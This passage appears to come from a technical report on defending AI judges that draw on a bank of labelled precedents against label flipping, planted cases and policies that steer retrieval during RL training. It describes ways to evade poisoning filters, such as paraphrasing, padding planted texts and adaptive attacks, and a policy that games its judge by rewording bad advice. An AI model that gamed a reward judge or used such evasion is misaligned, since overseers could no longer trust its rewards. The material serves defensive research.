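Defences based on agreement compare the retrieved cases with one another, so they can delete a correct precedent just because it is unusual. Label re-verification checks each case by itself. A second model, the verifier, decides the case again from its facts, without seeing the stored label, and the judge is given the verifier's verdict in place of that label. If someone had changed the label on a covert-monitoring case to "acceptable", the verifier would not see the change and might well decide "unacceptable" from the facts.

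### The re-verification experiment

Yao and colleagues tested this in their experiment with flipped labels, where DeepSeek decided 34 close calls with three retrieved cases each. They flipped up to half of the store's labels and used either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 as the verifier. In full verification, the verifier decided every retrieved case in a separate call. In selective verification, it first decided all three in one call and rated its confidence in each. It then made a separate call only for cases where its confidence was low or the keyword match was especially close.

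The middle columns show how many percentage points decisions moved toward the false labels, compared with decisions made from a clean store. The last column shows accuracy on 44 other requests with clear answers when a quarter of the labels were flipped at random.

| What DeepSeek saw | 25% flipped at random | 25% flipped, most retrievable cases | Accuracy on clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 | 40.2 | 94.7% |
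| Stored labels and an instruction to re-derive them | 10.8 | 39.2 | 97.0% |
| Facts without labels | 2.9 | 16.7 | 96.2% |
| No precedents | 7.8 | 18.6 | 89.4% |
| Full verification by DeepSeek | −2.0 | 4.9 | 97.0% |
| Full verification by Haiku | 3.9 | 9.8 | 96.2% |
| Selective verification by DeepSeek | 5.9 | 8.8 | 94.7% |
| Selective verification by Haiku | −1.0 | 9.8 | 97.0% |

When the false labels were on the most retrievable cases, every verifier removed at least 30 points of the deviation, and all four intervals excluded zero. Simpler measures helped little. Telling DeepSeek to re-derive each past decision left 39.2 points of deviation. Taking the majority of four decisions left 43.1, because the same false labels biased all four of them.

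Hiding the labels worked about as well as verification against random errors but left 16.7 points of deviation when the errors were targeted. DeepSeek received no false labels in that condition, so the deviation probably came from losing the correct ones. In the clean store, correct labels influence the verdicts in close cases. Without them, those verdicts shift back, which the measure counts as movement towards the false labels. Showing no precedents had a similar effect. Hiding the labels blocks false ones without extra work, but it also removes the correct ones, which carry the community's judgement.

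These deviations come from an analysis the researchers added later. Their planned measure also counted the verifier's own mistakes, and by that measure re-verification missed its goal. With a quarter of the labels flipped at random, the goal was to cut the shift by at least 70%, but the four variants cut it by an estimated 31% to 50%, and the interval for each estimate included zero.

A verifier that never reads the stored labels makes the same mistakes whether they are right or wrong. On the clean store, decisions based on verified labels differed from those based on stored labels 21.6% to 30.4% of the time. Much of this was ordinary variation, since repeating the decision with the stored labels changed it 14.7% of the time. The excess was clear for only one of the four verifiers. The test may also overstate how well DeepSeek verifies labels, because 96 of the 102 places for retrieved cases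 held near-copies whose labels DeepSeek had itself confirmed when the researchers built the store. Haiku didn't have this advantage, and its results were only slightly worse.

### When replacing labels makes the bank worse

Replacing every label with the verifier's gives the bank the verifier's error rate, whatever the bank's error rate was before. Suppose a bank of 500 cases has 10 wrong labels, and the verifier disagrees with 9 of them and with 49 of the 490 correct ones. Replacement would correct 9 labels and spoil 49, so wrong labels would rise from 10 to 50. In the experiment, a quarter of the labels were wrong, so the verifiers had far more to correct than they would in a carefully annotated bank. Replacement could still help a bank with few errors overall if most of them were in the cases that the policy retrieves.

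Verification does not prevent steering, because steering works even when the labels are correct. It is also weak against the judge's own mistakes if the same model judges and verifies, because that model may repeat them.

The verifier's input doesn't depend on the response under review, so an operator can check each stored case once per release of the bank. A bank of 500 cases would take 500 calls, while checking five precedents separately for each of the 76,800 responses in the earlier example would take 384,000. The verifier shouldn't see a case's stored explanation, since someone may have altered that too.

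### Does a capable verifier make precedents unnecessary?

Worked examples may help a judge even when a model supplies their verdicts. On clear requests, DeepSeek was right 89.4% of the time without precedents and 94.7% to 97.0% of the time with verified ones, a gain of 7 to 10 correct decisions out of 132. This is slight evidence against dropping the precedents when a model can decide them all correctly, although such a model could presumably decide the new response as well. The precedents' facts alone could explain the gain, since accuracy was 96.2% with the labels hidden.

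The objection is stronger for contested moral cases, where the label records what people decided and the verifier replaces it with its own verdict. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared models' moral evaluations with those of people on real dilemmas. The models' evaluations matched people's where most people agreed, but where people disagreed, they did not reflect the range of human judgements and drew on a narrower set of values. A verifier would therefore tend to confirm the labels on easy cases and overwrite some labels on contested cases, where a record of the community's decision is most useful. The judge would then treat the verifier's verdicts as the community's decisions.

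A verifier is safer if it only flags cases for possible review when it disagrees with the stored label, and leaves the label unchanged. In the example of 500 cases, it would flag 58, of which 9 would have wrong labels. Reviewers would find about one real error in every six flagged cases, which is manageable if they can tell which flags matter.

The annotators' recorded votes help show which stored cases need review. If six of seven annotators chose "unacceptable" and the verifier chooses "acceptable" in four tries out of five, a person should look at the case, because models usually agree with people when people agree with one another. Someone may have altered the facts, or the community may have a standard that the model doesn't share, in which case the label should stay. If the annotators split four to three, the verifier's disagreement is weak evidence of an error. The case then needs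 review only if its label decides many of the policy's verdicts, and it should go to a panel, since a single reviewer would only add one more opinion.

A verifier should also be able to answer that the facts are insufficient, as the human annotators in the refund study could. Such cases need more facts before anyone decides them again. Reviewers should read the facts before they see either verdict, and start with the cases whose labels would change the most rewards.

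### Filters that look for planted texts

Filters for factual question answering look for traces of how an attacker wrote a text. Texts generated for the same question tend to resemble one another, so *TrustRAG* (2025) sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters by their embeddings and treats an unusually dense cluster as suspicious. To catch a single planted text, it compares the word sequences that documents share. A second stage uses the model's own knowledge to help decide which documents to trust.

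Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, combine three checks:

- A different embedding model represents the retrieved documents, and the filter keeps only the largest of three clusters.
- The filter drops a document if its first 20 tokens overlap heavily with the question, because attackers often copy the question into a planted text to get it retrieved.
- A language model answers the question from memory, and the filter drops documents that strongly contradict that answer. If the model is unsure, the document stays.

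On the Natural Questions dataset, the first two checks cut the attack's success rate from 67% to 3%, and the overlap check alone cut it to 4%. But when the attacker paraphrased the question, the retriever still returned 4.97 of the 5 planted texts on average, and the overlap check removed almost none of them. The attack then succeeded 32% of the time against the first two checks and 15% against all three.

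*SeCon-RAG* (Si, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) removes a document from the corpus only if two tests both flag it. One test looks for texts that cluster too tightly. The other uses a language model to extract the people and things a text mentions, its purpose and the relations it describes, then compares them with those in a few verified documents. A later stage removes retrieved documents that conflict with the question, with other evidence or with the model's own knowledge.

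| Signal | Used by | Does a case bank offer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Several texts that closely resemble one another | TrustRAG, SeCon-RAG | Sometimes, but honest variations of one case resemble one another too |
| The question copied into the text | TRIS | Rarely, because a case's ordinary facts already place it near similar responses |
| Entities and relations unlike those in verified texts | SeCon-RAG | Only in badly written cases; a flipped label changes none of them |
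| Conflict with the model's own knowledge | All three | Yes for factual claims, but for verdicts this amounts to re-verification |

A mislabelled case contains no trace of an attack, because somebody wrote its facts honestly. A clustering filter could also remove good cases. Feng and colleagues generated variations of each seed case that differ in a single fact. These variations are useful to a judge, but they are so similar that the filter could flag them as mass-produced.

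TRIS also works poorly when few documents are retrieved. With five, it left the attack's success rate at 85% to 93%, because five documents are too few to cluster reliably. With ten or more, the rate was 3% to 4%. A judge that reads five precedents would therefore have to retrieve more for the filter to work on, and in a small bank many of the extra cases would be unrelated to the one being judged.

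Checks against a model's own knowledge also work differently on moral questions. Bin Munir and colleagues tested one such check, the third in their defence, on ten questions about events after the model's training. It abstained every time and removed none of 50 clean documents. A model asked about secret monitoring will often have an opinion rather than a gap in its knowledge, so the check might not abstain. Operators could still check new contributions for duplicates and send batches of near-identical cases to a reviewer.

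### Easy benchmarks and unreported false alarms

Two papers from October 2026 give reasons to distrust the success rates reported for such defences. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, surveyed 21 published evaluations. In eight of them, the planted texts demonstrably contained the target question word for word, and in five others the planted texts could be identified by their length or repetition. Twelve of the 21 did not report a false-positive rate (for a filter, the share of honest texts it wrongly flags) at the setting the defence would use.

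Passages planted by the PoisonedRAG attack include a copy of the target question, a clue that filters can use. When the copied question was deleted, the retriever still returned 93% of the passages for their target questions. A re-implementation of RAGuard, a published filter, missed 19.1% of the planted texts with the question and 76.3% without it.

In a second test, they padded short planted texts with shuffled words to the length of ordinary medical documents. TrustRAG's clustering stage had missed none of the unpadded texts but missed 82.7% of the padded ones. A detector of their own went from missing none to missing 98.6%. Yet its AUROC, the probability that it rates a random planted text as more suspicious than a random clean one, was 0.953. The detector mostly ranked the texts correctly, but nearly all the planted ones fell below its threshold, which the AUROC alone would not show.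 With the threshold reset to flag 5% of clean texts, the detector missed 32.1% of the planted ones.

A filter can also achieve near-perfect detection by removing almost everything. Kumar and Sahaym ran TrustRAG's released code on the top five passages for each of 100 questions. All five passages were planted for 86 questions, and the filter removed all five for 84. Their own version of TrustRAG's clustering stage missed under 1% of planted texts in a financial collection but also removed 66.5% of the clean ones.

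Apart from the run of TrustRAG's released code, these tests used only 40 questions per condition, mostly with re-implemented defences and attack texts regenerated from published templates. Copied questions and unusual lengths helped identify the collections where detection was easy, but predictions based on them were in the wrong direction for 40 of 90 combinations of collection, attack and defence. False alarms are worth checking regardless of those predictions. If a filter had a 5% chance of wrongly removing each honest case, independently of the others, about 23% of responses with five honest precedents would lose at least one.

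### Failures that a defence introduces

A defence can stop some attacks and cause others to succeed. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recorded four answers to each question, using clean and poisoned retrieval, each with and without the defence. They counted a failure as prevented if the attacker's answer disappeared when the defence was used, and as introduced if it appeared only with the defence.

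On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, an adapted version of TrustRAG prevented 20 failures and introduced 20, so the total stayed at 60. This scoring counted a response as a failure if it contained the attacker's answer. When the researchers read the 40 changed responses, they confirmed 16 of the prevented failures but only 6 of the introduced ones. In the other 14 introduced failures, the model had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a separate model judged the responses, the number endorsing the attacker's answer fell from 35 without the defence to 11 with it. The defence helped despite introducing some real failures, but whether it appeared to work depended on the scoring method.

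Warning the model about unreliable evidence made it endorse false claims more often. With one planted passage, the warning raised the number of answers that endorsed the false claim from 35 to 61 on HotpotQA and from 42 to 55 on Natural Questions. Detectors based on retrieval scores also failed when planted texts dominated. On HotpotQA, two of them stopped 59 of 60 such answers with one planted passage per question, but none of 96 with five. A filter's score against one bad entry therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will work in a part of the bank where most entries are bad.

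Dahal and Xiong could not determine whether TrustRAG preserved good answers on clean data, because their model judge gave uncertain verdicts on 147 of 200 answers in one dataset and 139 of 200 in the other. They tested adapted versions of the defences through a common interface, so their results don't show how the original systems rank. The four-way comparison is easier to apply to an AI judge than the scoring method is, because a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable can be scored without a text search.

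### An acceptance test for a judge's defence

The same comparison can be the main part of a test run before training. The tester fixes the defence's thresholds and the conditions for passing, then takes the following steps.

1. Collect responses that people agree are bad and, for each one, a matched response to the same prompt that they agree is good. The good ones reveal a defence that succeeds by rejecting everything. Keep contested responses in a separate group.
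2. Prepare a clean bank and several corrupted copies: labels flipped at random, labels flipped among the most retrieved cases, a single planted case, a majority of bad cases near some responses, and altered explanations. Add a copy with genuine but one-sided additions, which no label check can detect.
3. Judge every response with the clean bank and with each corrupted copy, with and without the defence. Count wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately, and record which ones the defence prevented and which it introduced.
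4. Repeat the undefended verdicts on the clean bank, because some verdicts will change by chance.
5. Compare the defence with simple alternatives: hiding the labels, removing the precedents, and removing the same number of cases at random. If a rule based only on a case's length catches as many planted cases as the defence does, the corrupted bank is too easy.

The following invented results show how to read the counts for one corrupted bank.

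| Bad responses accepted, out of 400 | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean bank | 20 | 28 |
| Corrupted bank | 100 | 40 |

The defence might have prevented 75 wrong acceptances on the corrupted bank and introduced 15, reducing the total from 100 to 40. On the clean bank, it might have raised the total from 20 to 28. One of Dahal and Xiong's measures, the reduction in the effect of poisoning, would give (100 − 20) − (40 − 28) = 68. This is higher than the net reduction of 60 because the measure counts the 8 errors added on the clean bank as an improvement, so it should never appear alone. In their tests, TrustRAG scored 12 on this measure without any net reduction in failures counted by text search.

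The builder also has to estimate how often corruption will occur. If a share x of the policy's bad responses meets corruption like that in the test, the defence prevents 60x wrong acceptances per 400 responses and adds 8(1 − x), so it reduces the total only if x is greater than 8/68, or about 12%. A builder who expects bad entries to affect 2% of responses would do better to reject this defence and spend the money on checking the bank.

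The bank should also include honest but unusual cases, because a defence is most likely to mistake these for bad ones. One example is the earlier precedent that allowed covert monitoring because a stranger had tried to meet the teenager. Annotators should agree firmly on each case, and a single decisive fact should separate it from similar cases with the opposite label. The tester then records how often the defence removes or relabels these cases, and how often that changes the verdict on a response that shares the decisive fact. To show with 95% confidence that a failure happens less than 2% of the time, the tester needs about 150 independent cases with no failures.

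The tester can't count wrong acceptances for contested responses, but can still report how often the defence changes the verdict on a clean bank, and in which direction. If most changes are towards acceptance, the defence itself makes the judge more lenient, and the policy could learn to exploit that.

In the last part of the test, someone who knows how the defence works should try to beat it, both by writing planted cases that avoid the signals it looks for and by rewording bad responses so that the defence discards strict precedents. An attempt succeeds only if the judge accepts the response, the response still gives the same advice and, for a planted case, the retriever returns that case. When Kumar and Sahaym attacked their own detector this way, with up to 500 trial queries per document, 97.7% of the planted texts got past it. Twenty failed attempts are weak evidence of safety, since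 an attack that works 14% of the time would fail twenty times in a row in about one test in twenty. A policy in training makes thousands of attempts, so the tester should also run the policy's own samples through the defence and have people read the bad responses that it newly accepts.

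## Detecting and repairing biased rewards during training

A judge that passes its acceptance test can still give biased rewards later, because the policy keeps changing and its new responses may lead the judge to retrieve cases it never retrieved during the test. Operators can find these rewards only if they record how the judge reached each one.

### What to log

Wang and colleagues, who planted known biases in their judges, built a language-model agent that looks for the start of exploitation in logs of the training step, input, output and score. For a judge with precedents, such a log could show that something had changed but not which cases were involved. Each entry should also include:

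- the group the response belonged to and the advantage it received
- the exact text of the query, which differs from the response if a summariser wrote it
- the retrieved cases in order, with their similarity scores and the labels the judge saw, and the next few cases below the cutoff
- the versions of the bank, the embedding model, the judge and its prompt
- the verdict and the judge's stated reason

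The judge should also grade a random sample of responses without precedents. Sampling five of the 256 responses at each step adds 1,500 verdicts to a 300-step run. Precedents can also correct a judge, so a gap between the two verdicts doesn't prove bias. Yao and colleagues gave DeepSeek 24 cases that one step of arithmetic could settle, such as counting days against a 14-day limit. It got 79.9% right without precedents, 93.8% with correctly labelled ones and 81.2% with flipped labels, although the difference between correct and flipped labels did not meet their criterion. A gap that widens during the run is more informative.

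Operators also need a fixed set of prompts that never enter training. Every 10 steps, Lyu and colleagues had their policy answer the same 100 problems twice each, and compared the judge's verdicts with those of a checker hidden from the policy. They measured exploitation relative to its level at step 0, so the judge's initial errors didn't set off the alarm. Their alarm threshold of five percentage points suits a pattern that starts out rare. For an acceptance rate near one half, five points is only one standard error of the difference between two sets of 200 responses, so the alarm would often go off by chance.

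Moral advice has no hidden checker, so people have to rate the responses without seeing the training step, the retrieved precedents or the judge's verdict. Each batch should mix responses from early and late in training. Otherwise, if raters become stricter over time, their ratings could hide a real improvement.

A general benchmark can't replace these ratings. In the experiments with planted biases, a policy that had learned to praise itself scored 23.7 on instruction following, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bias. But on Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers to general requests, the self-praising policy scored higher, 10.5 to 8.5.

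### When the share of lenient precedents rises

If the policy is steering retrieval, the share of retrieved cases labelled acceptable should rise while the blind ratings stay flat. The invented figures in this table describe two possible runs that start from the same policy and use the same fixed prompts and the same bank.

| Invented figures | Step 0 | Step 200, with steering | Step 200, with better advice |
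|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved cases labelled acceptable | 34% | 61% | 61% |
| Judge accepts, with precedents | 30% | 58% | 58% |
| Judge accepts, without precedents | 31% | 36% | 54% |
| Blind raters accept | 29% | 28% | 55% |

The first two rows are the same in both runs, so the operator can't detect steering from retrieval and reward alone. In the run with better advice, the policy has learned to tell parents to inform the teenager, so cases of open monitoring are the right precedents. In the run with steering, the policy still recommends secret reading but calls it a safety check. The operator can confirm steering by swapping the precedents retrieved for early and late responses, as in the paraphrase audit.

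With 200 responses rated at each step, the change in the raters' acceptance rate is uncertain by about plus or minus nine percentage points. The ratings would be enough to detect the improvement in the last column, but could miss a five-point improvement. A model can also improve and steer retrieval in the same run, so the operator should check separately whether the lenient share rises among responses that the raters reject.

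On a contested question, raters can instead record what each response recommends. If 70% of responses recommend secret reading at both step 0 and step 200, the advice hasn't changed, whatever the raters think of it.

The lenient share can also rise because the prompts or the bank changed. If it rises in training but not on the fixed prompts, the operator should suspect a change in the training prompts. To test for a change in the bank, the operator can search the current version with queries logged at step 0. If those queries now retrieve a larger share of lenient cases than they did then, the change in the bank explains at least part of the rise.

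The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes *Evaluator Stress Tests*, a check that operators can run at each checkpoint. It alters the policy's outputs and compares the evaluator's reaction to formatting changes with its reaction to a loss of quality. For a judge with precedents, the operator could reword some of the policy's current responses and remove a safeguard from others. If rewording changes more verdicts than removing the safeguard does, recent gains in reward are suspect.

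### When a few cases support many rewards

A possible sign of poisoning is that the judge retrieves the same few cases for a growing share of the responses it accepts. In another invented example, the judge accepts 3,840 responses in the first 50 steps and retrieves case 212, which is labelled acceptable, for 77 of them (2%). Between steps 151 and 200, it accepts 5,120 responses and retrieves that case for 563 of them (11%).

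A change in the prompts could explain the rise. Suppose 384 of the early acceptances concerned teenagers' phones, so case 212 appeared in 20% of them. If the developers then switched to prompts mostly about phones, the later period might have 2,800 such acceptances, and the case would still appear in 20%. If the later period had only 640, the case would appear in 88%, and the prompts couldn't explain the rise.

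Even 88% doesn't prove poisoning. The policy may have converged on one good answer that this case happens to fit, or the bank may hold few other cases on the topic. Steering towards an unpoisoned lenient case would also produce the same concentration. The operator therefore has to examine the case. If its label contradicts the annotators' majority, the label is wrong, regardless of why the policy retrieved it.

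### Tracing a verdict to a case

If the precedents' labels decide the verdict by a binding vote, the operator can remove each precedent in turn and recount. If the precedents are only advisory, each removal requires many new verdicts, because the judge can return different verdicts on identical input. With 100 verdicts for each version, the difference between two acceptance rates near one half is uncertain by about 14 percentage points. Testing five precedents takes 600 calls, including 100 with the full set. If the judge answers without reasoning first and the operator can read the probability it assigns to each verdict, one call per version is enough, for a total of six.

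The removed case's place should stay empty when the aim is to measure that case's influence. Filling it with the sixth case shows what would happen if the operator deleted the removed case from the bank. Removal also takes away both the label and the facts, which pushed approval in opposite directions in the refund experiments, so a case with a strong label effect might seem to have no influence. Hiding only the label, then reversing it, separates the label's effect from that of the facts.

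Removing one case at a time fails to identify which cases caused a verdict when several could each produce it, because the others still support it. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions for which the system had retrieved 50 texts, five of them planted. When texts were ranked by the effect of removing them, only 24% to 34% of the top five were planted. When they were ranked by the effect of showing the model each text alone, 74% to 87% were. Five precedents have only 32 subsets, so an operator can test every combination for a few important verdicts.

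AttnTrace avoids these repeated tests by using attention weights, which are numbers inside a language model that reflect how strongly each output token draws on each input token. It scores each text by averaging its five highest weights, since most of the others are noise. When several texts support the same answer, the model's attention spreads across them, so AttnTrace repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the texts. Between 89% and 96% of the texts it named were planted. In a separate test with three planted texts per question, removing the five texts it ranked highest cut the attack's success rate from 49% to 4%, close to the 6% measured without an attack.

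The operator needs access to the judge's internal weights to use AttnTrace. For closed models, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B as a stand-in and still found most planted texts, but a stand-in may not weigh precedents as the judge does. AttnTrace always names a set number of texts, even if none are bad, so with five precedents only their ranking is useful. If the top-ranked precedent has a long explanation, a method like the one in *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), which traces an output to a span of characters within a retrieved text, could help locate the altered sentence.

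*Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that checks retrieved texts for signs of poisoning before the model answers. TRACE calculates how much a small change in each token of a retrieved text would alter the probability of the phrase "Yes, the answer is:". It collects influential words that recur across texts, then repeats the calculation with those words in place of the phrase. If influential words again recur across texts, it flags the retrieved texts as poisoned.

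| Method | What the figure measures | Reported result | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one text at a time | Named texts that were planted | 24–34% | 19–33 |
| Showing one text alone | Named texts that were planted | 74–87% | About 2 |
| AttnTrace | Named texts that were planted | 89–96% | 6–9 |
| TRACE, most sensitive setting | Poisoned questions flagged | 95–100% | 1–9 |
| RAGForensics, re-implemented | Poisoned questions flagged | 85–99% | 5–17 |

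The first three results come from the AttnTrace tests and the last two from the TRACE tests, so the percentages aren't comparable across the two groups.

In a more balanced setting, TRACE flagged 88% of poisoned questions and 13% of clean ones. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 questions were poisoned, it would flag about 88 of them and about 1,300 clean ones. On 17 clean questions where at least three texts supported the correct answer, the false-alarm rate was 39%. Precedents often agree, and their labels repeat the same word by design, so TRACE could easily mistake their agreement for an attack. It also isn't designed to catch a single planted text.

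### Wrong facts and contested verdicts

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, which starts from an answer a user has reported as wrong. It shows a language model the question, the wrong answer and one retrieved text at a time, and asks whether the text led to that answer. It removes the texts that did and searches again until it has found k texts that pass this check. This suits factual questions, because an accurate text rarely supports a wrong answer.

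Suppose someone complains that the judge should have rejected the safety-check advice. This procedure would remove the three cases of open monitoring because they led the judge to accept the advice. It would then retrieve other lenient cases and remove those too, until only strict ones remained. A complaint from someone with the opposite view would remove the strict cases instead.

Attribution can show which case moved a verdict, but not whether it should have. The operator therefore has to look for faults that people with opposing moral views would both recognise:

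- the label contradicts the annotators' recorded votes
- someone changed the facts or the explanation without approval
- the same advice receives a different verdict in other words

If none of these applies, the complaint may be about the community's standard or the judge. Zhang and colleagues note that a model can give wrong answers without poisoning, because of what it learned in training. If the judge accepts the advice just as often without seeing precedents, the bank probably isn't responsible.

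### Repairing the rewards

Once the operator has found a bad case, the repair starts with the rewards it produced.

1. **Stop using the case.** Keep a copy for the investigation, and leave responses that retrieve it out of the updates until a corrected bank is ready.
2. **Find every reward that relied on it.** Search the log for the case's identifier and collect the whole group around each affected response. If the system stores verdicts as new cases, follow those that used the bad case as a precedent. If a small judge was trained on affected verdicts, it needs retraining.
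3. **Judge those responses again.** Use the corrected bank, and repeat the verdicts with the old bank to see how many change by chance. Then recalculate the advantages for each group.
4. **Decide whether to return to an earlier checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy from a particular step.

For the third step, suppose 900 accepted responses had retrieved the bad case. When the judge evaluates them again, it rejects 560 with the corrected bank and 110 with the old one, so about 450 of the acceptances depended on the error. These figures are invented, but in the mathematics runs a few hundred undeserved rewards were enough for exploitation to begin.

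The whole group matters because one undeserved acceptance changes every advantage in it. If the judge had also rejected the lone safety check in the first example, all eight advantages would have been zero.

Steering may leave no bad precedent to remove. If so, the operator has to change how the judge retrieves or combines precedents, and rejudge the responses whose judgments drew on the affected group of lenient precedents.

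### What deletion leaves in the policy

Deleting a case changes future rewards, but past rewards have already changed the policy's weights, and further training may not reverse those changes. Suppose 90% of the policy's responses to a prompt now call secret reading a safety check. If samples are independent, all eight responses in a group will do so 43% of the time. A corrected judge that rejects all eight gives them the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group. The same happens if the other responses in a group give the same bad advice in plain words, because the judge rejects those too. The policy learns from a group only when the judge accepts some responses and rejects others.

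A learned habit can also earn rewards through other weaknesses in the judge. The steered wording in the earlier example had an exposure of 3.1 when 2% of responses used it. If 30% now use it and the corrected judge accepts only 10% of those, exposure is 7.7. The wording would still spread only if the judge accepted it more often than the other responses in the group, but even a small remaining weakness would produce more undeserved rewards than the original one did. A penalty for diverging from the reference model would gradually weaken the habit, along with useful things the policy had learned.

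The operator should run the fixed prompts on each saved version of the policy and choose the last checkpoint from before the wording became more common. Going back only to the step where the alarm went off would probably be too late, because in nearly all of the runs with planted biases where exploitation occurred, use of the shortcut rose by at least 40% in the 100 steps after its onset.

Before discarding later progress, the operator can train a copy of the current policy for about 30 steps with the corrected judge. This takes roughly half an hour at the scale of the mathematics runs. If the wording becomes less common and the blind ratings do not fall, training can continue from that copy. If the wording persists, returning to the earlier checkpoint is safer. The restored policy should then write new responses, because those in the log came from later versions.

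Returning to a checkpoint doesn't guarantee a better run, because another pattern may become dominant, as happened in the patched mathematics runs. The operator should therefore measure exposure again, using the corrected bank and the chosen checkpoint, before training resumes. Banning the phrase "safety check" would be a poor fix, since it would penalize good advice that uses the phrase, and other wordings could still retrieve the same cases.
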